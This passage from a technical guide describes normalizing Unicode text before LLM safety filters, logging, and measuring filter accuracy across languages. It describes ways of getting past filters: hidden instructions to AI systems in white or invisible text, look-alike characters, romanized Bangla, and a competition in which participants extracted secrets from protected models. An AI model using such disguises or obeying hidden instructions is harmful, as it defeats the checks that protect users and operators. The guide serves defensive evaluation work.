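2. **Decode the text once.** All components have to start from the same code points. Given the bytes E3 80 22, some converters discard all three as damaged, while others keep the last one, an ordinary quotation mark, the Unicode Consortium reports. If nobody states the encoding, a later program may also guess a different one, as MITRE warns. Damaged bytes become U+FFFD. This step also undoes escapes that the transport format added, but leaves alone any that the user typed, for instance in a question about programming.
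3. **Apply NFC.** The context rules for joiners expect text in this form.
4. **Remove misplaced invisible characters.** The program counts them first, then follows the rules from the two previous sections. This has to happen before any check, or the service would repeat the "deXlete" mistake.
5. **Apply NFC again.** A deletion can bring a letter and an accent together.
6. **Insert the message into the prompt template and measure its length.** Joining can undo normalization, and earlier steps can change the number of tokens. If the classifier accepts less text than the model, the service has to check a long message in overlapping parts.
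7. **Make the word-list copy.** Starting from the finished text means that the copy can't contain anything the model won't receive. The program deletes the remaining invisible characters, then applies NFKC and case folding. A second copy holds the skeletons.
8. **Run every check.** The word list searches the copies, and the classifiers and guard models read the finished text.
9. **Send the finished text without further changes.** The service can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, at step 8 and compare it with one computed just before the tokenizer. For a closed model, the last place to do this is the outgoing request.

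Steps 3 to 5 belong in one function, which every component should call instead of keeping its own version. If running the function a second time changes the text, the message needs a slower check, for the reason Spotify discovered.

Suppose a user asks for help with a notice about a café in Moscow. The message includes a word containing a soft hyphen (U+00AD), pasted from a web page, a floor area written as 10², and the Persian word for "a letter", which contains a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C).

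| Stage | Accent | Pasted word | Persian | Number | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | cafe + U+0301 | infor + U+00AD + mation | نامه‌ای | 10² | Москва |
| After step 3 | café | infor + U+00AD + mation | نامه‌ای | 10² | Москва |
| After step 4 | café | information | نامه‌ای | 10² | Москва |
| After step 5 | café | information | نامه‌ای | 10² | Москва |
| Classifier and model | café | information | نامه‌ای | 10² | Москва |
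| Word-list copy | café | information | نامهای | 102 | москва |

The text sent to the model omits the soft hyphen but keeps everything the user meant. The word-list copy contains "names" instead of "a letter" and 102 instead of 10², so the filter has to recheck the finished text before acting on a match with "names" or 102.

### Reading the rendered text

None of these steps detects white letters on a white page. Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images, can recover roughly what a person sees. The service renders the document as an image, runs OCR on it, and compares the result with the stored text.

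*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) applies such a test to PDF files and web pages. The tool first looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical instructions to an AI system. It then renders only the region around each suspicious passage, runs OCR on it, and lists the words that are in the stored text but not in the image. It raises an alarm only if it finds both a suspicious passage and missing words, so an article that openly discusses such instructions passes, whereas a text classifier alone might flag it.

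Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It raised three alarms, all false and caused by OCR errors. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, but this is limited evidence because Murray found most of them by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list. Instructions that are worded differently or written in other languages might never reach the OCR stage. Two of the three false alarms came from text with non-English letters, so a multilingual service should expect more false alarms.

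The tool took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or nearly 62 hours for the whole set. It took 44 seconds per real document, most of which were shorter. Such delays are acceptable when a service adds files to a search index overnight, but not while someone waits for an answer. OCR is rarely worthwhile for a typed message, since a program can find invisible characters directly from their code points.

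OCR output is also a poor replacement for the stored text. OCR removes invisible characters and near-identical look-alikes, but *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) found that standard OCR models struggle with visibly altered text that people can still read. *When Vision Fails* (2023) adds that unusual accents can cause OCR errors. For PDFs, *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector limited to the embedded text can miss content in the pixels, while one limited to OCR can miss content hidden in the file. A service therefore needs to compare the embedded text with the OCR output and look for content missing from either one, whereas Murray's tool reports only words missing from the image.

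*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes a more radical step, in which the service converts untrusted documents and tool results to images and gives the model only the images. This should keep characters with no visible effect from reaching the model. It also creates a new gap if the safety filter still reads the text, because the filter and the model then work from different versions of the same document.

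### Entry points that audits miss

**Retrieved documents** often pass through a cleaning step made for search. One common method decomposes the text and drops everything outside ASCII, which translit's documentation shows reduces "Привет мир" (hello world) to a single space. The library's alternative converts it to "Privet mir", so a search can still find the document. The service should keep both forms only in the index. When a search finds the document, the service should fetch the original passage and put it through the same steps as a typed message.

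Tool results commonly arrive as JSON, a data format that can write é as `\u00e9`. A filter that searches the raw JSON for "café" will then find nothing, although the model may receive the decoded word, so the filter has to run after decoding. Schwarz recommends decoding in a restricted stage that isn't allowed to execute anything, and attaching a trust level to every piece of text passed between components. A document fetched by a tool could then never gain the authority of the operator's instructions.

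**File names** reach the model whenever a service lists a user's uploads, but many filters check only the files' contents. Cleaning the names can cause a different problem. If the gateway composes the accents in a name from a Mac, some storage systems won't find the file when the model tries to open it. SEI's rules, listed in InformIT's *The CERT® Oracle® Secure Coding Standard for Java*, call for a subset of ASCII in file names. A service can follow this without renaming users' files if it opens each upload by an internal ASCII identifier and cleans and checks the visible name like any other text.

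**Stored memory** can hold text that passed an older filter. Schwarz proposes dividing memory into zones with different privileges and saving every write as a new version with its origin, so that text from an untrusted zone can't override more trusted instructions. The record should also include the version of the Unicode cleaning function, so that when the service loads text cleaned by an outdated version, it can clean and check that text again. Schwarz expects that such controls may increase refusals, particularly where the origin is missing, so an operator should add origins to existing memories before enforcing the controls.

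Streamed output arrives in pieces, and a forbidden word can begin in one piece and end in the next. If the longest entry on the word list has L characters after folding, the filter has to keep the last L − 1 folded characters and search them together with the next piece. It also has to hold back the corresponding text, or the user will already have seen the start of the word. A classifier needs longer passages, so a service may prefer to check whole sentences. The filter should also check the text as the app will display it, because a web page turns codes such as `&#233;` into é.

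### What to log

A log should let an auditor reconstruct what each component read and why it reached its verdict.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The original text, its entry point and its stated encoding | Repeating the whole process |
| Each deletion or replacement, with code point and position | Finding damage to ordinary text |
| Hashes of the text that each filter checked and the text sent to the tokenizer | Detecting later changes |
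| Verdicts and scores, and whether a match occurred only in the folded copy | Measuring false alarms from folding |
| Versions of the cleaning function, Unicode data, word list, filters and tokenizer | Explaining why a verdict changed after an update |

The log has to show the text that the filter checked. In a faulty example from *pyscg-0044*, a Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the program searches the raw text but writes the NFKC version into its alert. An auditor reading that alert would wrongly conclude that the program had searched the normalized text.

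SEI's rules also forbid logging unsanitized input. A line break in a message can create what looks like a separate log entry, so the log should show line breaks, invisible characters and directional controls as visible codes. Full messages contain private information, so the operator may want to delete the originals after a short period and keep only the hashes, versions and counts. Hashes of short messages need the same access controls as the text, because anyone who guesses the wording can confirm it by computing the hash.

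## Measuring whether normalization helps

To find out whether normalization makes a filter more accurate, an operator has to run the filter with and without it on texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. Logs aren't enough for this, because they record the text each filter received but not whether the filter classified it correctly.

### Misses, false alarms and flips

| Measure | Definition |
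|---|---|
| Miss rate | The share of harmful texts that the filter lets through |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless texts that the filter flags |
| Flip rate | The share of texts whose verdict changes when only the encoding changes |

The flip rate is the easiest of these to measure because it needs no labels. If x′ is the message x in another encoding, the verdict flips when V(f(x′)) differs from V(f(x)). A low flip rate is weak evidence by itself, since a filter that blocks everything has a flip rate of zero.

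Many studies report F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for several categories or languages. F1 and macro F1 are both useful for ranking filters, but F1 can rise even as false alarms become more common.

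An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose a service receives 9,500 harmless messages in English and 500 in Hindi, and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the English ones and 8% of the Hindi ones. The overall rate is under 0.9%, yet almost half of the false alarms are on Hindi messages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter for model answers, therefore reports the rates of false alarms and missed harmful answers for each language group. For Arabic, the filter flagged 6.2% of harmless answers and missed 7.4% of harmful ones.

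In the filter's predecessor, non-Latin script alone could raise the "unsafe" score, a fault that an English-only test would not have found. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that special training data only partly fixed this, and that such false alarms had become the main type of error.

Evaluations should report the false-alarm rate and the miss rate together. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if a report gives only false alarms. A filter that works poorly in Arabic may flag few Arabic messages, which keeps its false-alarm rate low while harmful messages pass.

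An operator also cannot assume that English is always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably 61 chat model configurations refused harmful requests in ten languages, and found that 22 of them failed most often in English.

### Changing the harmless texts too

A test that alters only the harmful texts can make a bad filter look good. Shill and Nandi (2026) showed this in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, using nine detectors of AI-written text and two English collections. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents, then made the same changes to human and machine text.

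Altering only the machine text appeared to improve detection in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and change. None of these gains remained significant once the human text was altered the same way. One detector flagged 98% of the human documents with invisible characters inserted, because it classified altered text as machine-written regardless of its source. Cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1%.

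A safety filter can fail in the same way. If it flagged every message with an invisible character, it would catch all the harmful texts in a one-sided test, but it would also flag every correctly spelled Persian message that contains a non-joiner. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for guard models, reports false alarms for ordinary queries. For adversarial queries, it reports only how often a guard flags them as unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

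Shill and Nandi also criticise earlier work for choosing a new threshold for each condition, which hides any change in false alarms. An operator should fix the threshold before the test, because a live filter can't adjust it for each disguised message.

### Cleaning text in front of a classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a cleaning step in front of a Polish classifier that looks for hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The step replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes up spaced-out letters, shortens repeated letters, and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters. It protects web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers. The team altered 520 prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without the step:

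| Prompts | Macro F1 without cleaning | Macro F1 with cleaning | Flipped decisions without cleaning | Flipped decisions with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Average of all six changes | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The classifier scored 0.496 on the unaltered prompts, so cleaning recovered all of the loss from look-alikes and nearly 90% of the loss from spaces. The loss from look-alikes was small, probably because the classifier had seen such substitutions in training. When the team combined several changes, cleaning recovered only about half of the loss. The flip rates count decisions about individual categories, five per prompt, so the share of prompts with at least one flip could be higher.

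The same team created the disguises and the normalization step that reverses them, and it calls the test "a partly closed loop". The results show that the step works on disguises its developers anticipated. They provide little evidence of how well it would work against someone who studies it and looks for disguises it misses.

The test also can't measure how cleaning affects false alarms, because all 520 prompts are harmful. Of these, 505 concern crime, and when Górski and colleagues chose thresholds using this collection alone, the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime. With thresholds from a more balanced collection, it flagged 5.5% of harmless texts. The macro F1 scores are unreliable because only four prompts count as vulgar, and those four determine a fifth of the score.

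Shill and Nandi did measure the effect on harmless text. They compared a table of 47 look-alikes with the full Unicode confusables data, which has 1,861 mappings to ASCII:

| | Table of 47 look-alikes | Full Unicode data |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered documents that cleaning rewrote | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full data removed more look-alikes but also damaged ordinary text, which is another reason to use skeletons only for matching. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), NFKC alone made no difference against look-alikes from other scripts, as expected.

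### Having a language model restore the letters

Any fixed table will miss characters that nobody has listed. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found look-alikes new to their collection of offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022. Earlier research they review had shown that altered characters could defeat models published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face.

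NFC and NFKD barely changed the text. Two other methods used language models to restore it. In the direct method, the model decided which characters to replace with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model filled in the blanks from context. The direct method worked better, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did better than Llama 3.1 8B.

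The team then ran four existing hate-speech classifiers on 700 real tweets. The scores are F1:

| Classifier | Tweets as posted | Restored by GPT-4o-mini, direct method | Restored by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Text restored by the model helped the classifiers almost as much as text restored by a person. However, the F1 scores don't show the increase in false alarms. For every 100 hateful tweets, classifier 4 caught 16 before restoration and 75 afterwards. Although its precision rose from 0.49 to 0.58, the number of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 17 to about 54. The look-alike characters had apparently kept this classifier from flagging harmless tweets as well, and restoring the text returned it to its ordinary error rate.

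This method works better as a second check on suspicious English messages than as a first step for all traffic. It adds a model call to each message, and the restoring model may change words that were correct. An instruction to replace non-Latin letters would also ruin a Russian message. The service should give the filter the restored text only as an extra copy, and only where words mix scripts.

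### Why normalizing the training data can hurt

An operator who trains a classifier has to decide whether to normalize its training data as well. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, varied the two steps separately for a detector of AI-written English. They measured the share of machine-written texts that it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. These are the results for their simpler design, in which the detector reads only the text:

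| Training text | Text in use | Machine-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 93.8% |
| Original | Normalized | 96.6% |
| Normalized | Original | 79.5% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |

Part of the training data came from RAID, which contains each text in its original form and in several altered forms. Three of the alterations change only look-alike characters, invisible characters or spaces, so cleaning turned those copies back into the original text, and the program that removes duplicates then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector therefore never learned from text with those alterations, and it did badly on such text when it wasn't cleaned first.

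The evidence for normalizing the text a detector receives in use is stronger than the evidence against normalizing its training data. Each comparison of original and normalized input uses the same trained detector, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gain. Comparisons of original and normalized training data use different runs, and three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure. When the input is normalized, detectors trained on normalized text do only 2.1 points worse in the simpler design and 7.3 points worse in a version with extra handcrafted features, and either difference could be chance. The large losses, of 14 and 18 points, occur only when a detector trained on normalized text receives the original text.

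Cooper and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their classifiers had an F1 of 0.92 or 0.93 when retrained and tested on tweets restored by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.70 to 0.88 when trained and tested on the tweets as posted. Normalizing the training data did no visible harm there because the classifiers were tested on the same kind of text.

The clearest lesson for safety filters is to avoid training on cleaned text and then running the filter on raw text. This can happen by accident, for instance when a team cleans its training data with a script that it never adds to the live service. Keeping the original text in the training data is also a sensible precaution against disguises that the cleaning step misses. The effect probably won't be the same size for safety filters, since few safety datasets are likely to contain so many altered copies of each text. Detectors of AI writing also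 rely on style and word probabilities, which odd characters may disrupt more than they would a judgement about meaning.

A safety filter trained on original text could learn to treat unusual characters as a sign of harm, because disguised letters may appear mostly in harmful messages. It would then flag a harmless post in decorative letters, much as HaloGuard 1.0 reacted to non-Latin script. In RAID, the detector couldn't use alterations as a clue because human and machine texts received the same ones. Safety training data should therefore include harmless texts with the same characters as the harmful ones.

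Normalizing input at inference made no measurable difference to how well Mady and colleagues' detectors separated human-written from machine-generated text on two collections without altered characters. That result holds only for English, because their cleaning step strips accents, deletes all format characters and replaces Cyrillic letters, which would damage Vietnamese, Persian and Russian text.

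### What normalization doesn't reach

Some ways of getting past a filter don't depend on characters. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) analysed a 2024 competition at the SaTML security conference, in which participants tried to extract a secret from protected language models. Maloyan sorts the successful methods into four classes and concludes that normalizing the input stops three of them. The fourth makes a forbidden request seem legitimate, so rewriting the characters doesn't stop it. Maloyan recommends keeping the operator's instructions strictly separate from the user's text.

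Normalization in this analysis also includes decoding and reformatting, which are not part of any Unicode normalization form. A three-layer defence reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to 15–25%, but that reduction doesn't measure how much normalization contributed.

Ordinary users can also write in a way that Unicode normalization leaves alone. Many Bangla speakers type their language in Latin letters, and Unicode has no rule that turns these back into Bengali script. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested this with 2,049 prompts, each in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla with another language. Six general language models acted as classifiers:

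| Filter | Unsafe prompts passed as safe, Bengali script | Unsafe prompts passed as safe, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |

The six models also answered less safely when users wrote in Latin letters. The share of appropriate responses to unsafe prompts fell from 78.3% to 68.0%.

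Training on all three written forms worked much better. A small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained this way passed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts in any form. A version trained only on Bengali script scored a macro F1 of 87.2 on that script but 39.4 on Latin letters. A service with many Bangla users therefore needs a filter trained on romanized text, whether or not it normalizes text.

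These figures are somewhat uncertain. A translation model produced the romanized prompts and nobody checked them by hand, so real users may spell words differently. Of the 698 harmless test prompts, 576 are customer complaints built from templates, which a classifier can easily learn to recognise. The results are therefore weak evidence about false alarms on everyday Bangla.

### A minimal test plan

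1. **Collect texts in each language.** Harmless messages should come from real traffic, with the users' permission or after removal of personal details. If the filter wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.
2. **Make altered copies of harmless and harmful texts alike.** The string pairs from the parity tests are a good start. Someone other than the developer of the cleaning step should prepare a further set and keep it secret until the test, which avoids the closed loop in the Polish study.
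3. **Fix the thresholds, then run four conditions:** original and altered text, each with and without cleaning.
4. **Repeat some identical texts.** A guard model may give different answers to the same text, and the flip rate has to exceed this background level to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that chat models were less consistent in languages with little training data.
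5. **Report misses, false alarms and flips** by language, type of change and message length. Length matters because chat messages are short. One detector in Shill and Nandi's study flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.
6. **Replay a sample of live traffic with and without cleaning.** Apart from random variation, a filter that judges each message separately can change its verdict only where cleaning changed the text, so reviewers need to read only the few messages where both changed.

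Because every text appears in each condition, the operator can compare verdicts in pairs. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues used, ignores texts where nothing changed. If b texts went from a right verdict to a wrong one and c went the other way, it computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For Gemma 4, one of the models Kabir and colleagues tested, writing the prompts in Latin letters turned about 64 right answers wrong and about 49 wrong answers right. The formula gives 1.7, so the model's overall accuracy didn't clearly change. More than 5% of its answers still switched between right and wrong, which the average doesn't show.

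Sabadin and colleagues warn that tests overstate the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, even when a system serves all of them equally. If the true false-alarm rate is 2% in each of eleven languages and the operator tests 200 harmless messages in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about three percentage points through chance alone.

### False alarms at realistic traffic

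Most test collections contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than a live service receives. Górski and colleagues cite figures showing that Bielik Guard, another Polish filter, flagged 2.83% of messages in real user traffic, and that 77.7% of those flags were correct. For every 100,000 messages, that means about 2,200 correct flags and 630 false alarms.

Now take a filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and, like the Polish classifier with its balanced thresholds, wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones. Assume that 3% of live messages are harmful:

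| | Balanced test | One day of live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 97,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 2,700 |
| False alarms | 55 | 5,335 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 34% |

The filter's error rates are the same in both columns, but on live traffic about two flags in three are wrong.

Operators can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a cleaning step is worth having. Suppose 2% of the harmful messages, or 60 a day, contain disguised characters, and cleaning raises the share of these that the filter catches from 40% to 90%. The filter then catches 30 more harmful messages a day. If cleaning also raises the false-alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points, it adds 194 false alarms a day, or more than six for each extra catch. An increase of 0.02 points would add only about 19, which most operators would probably accept.

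The harm from false alarms also depends on how they are distributed across languages. If all 194 extra false alarms occur among 1,000 harmless Persian messages, the overall rate rises only from 5.5% to 5.7%, but the rate for Persian messages rises by more than 19 percentage points.
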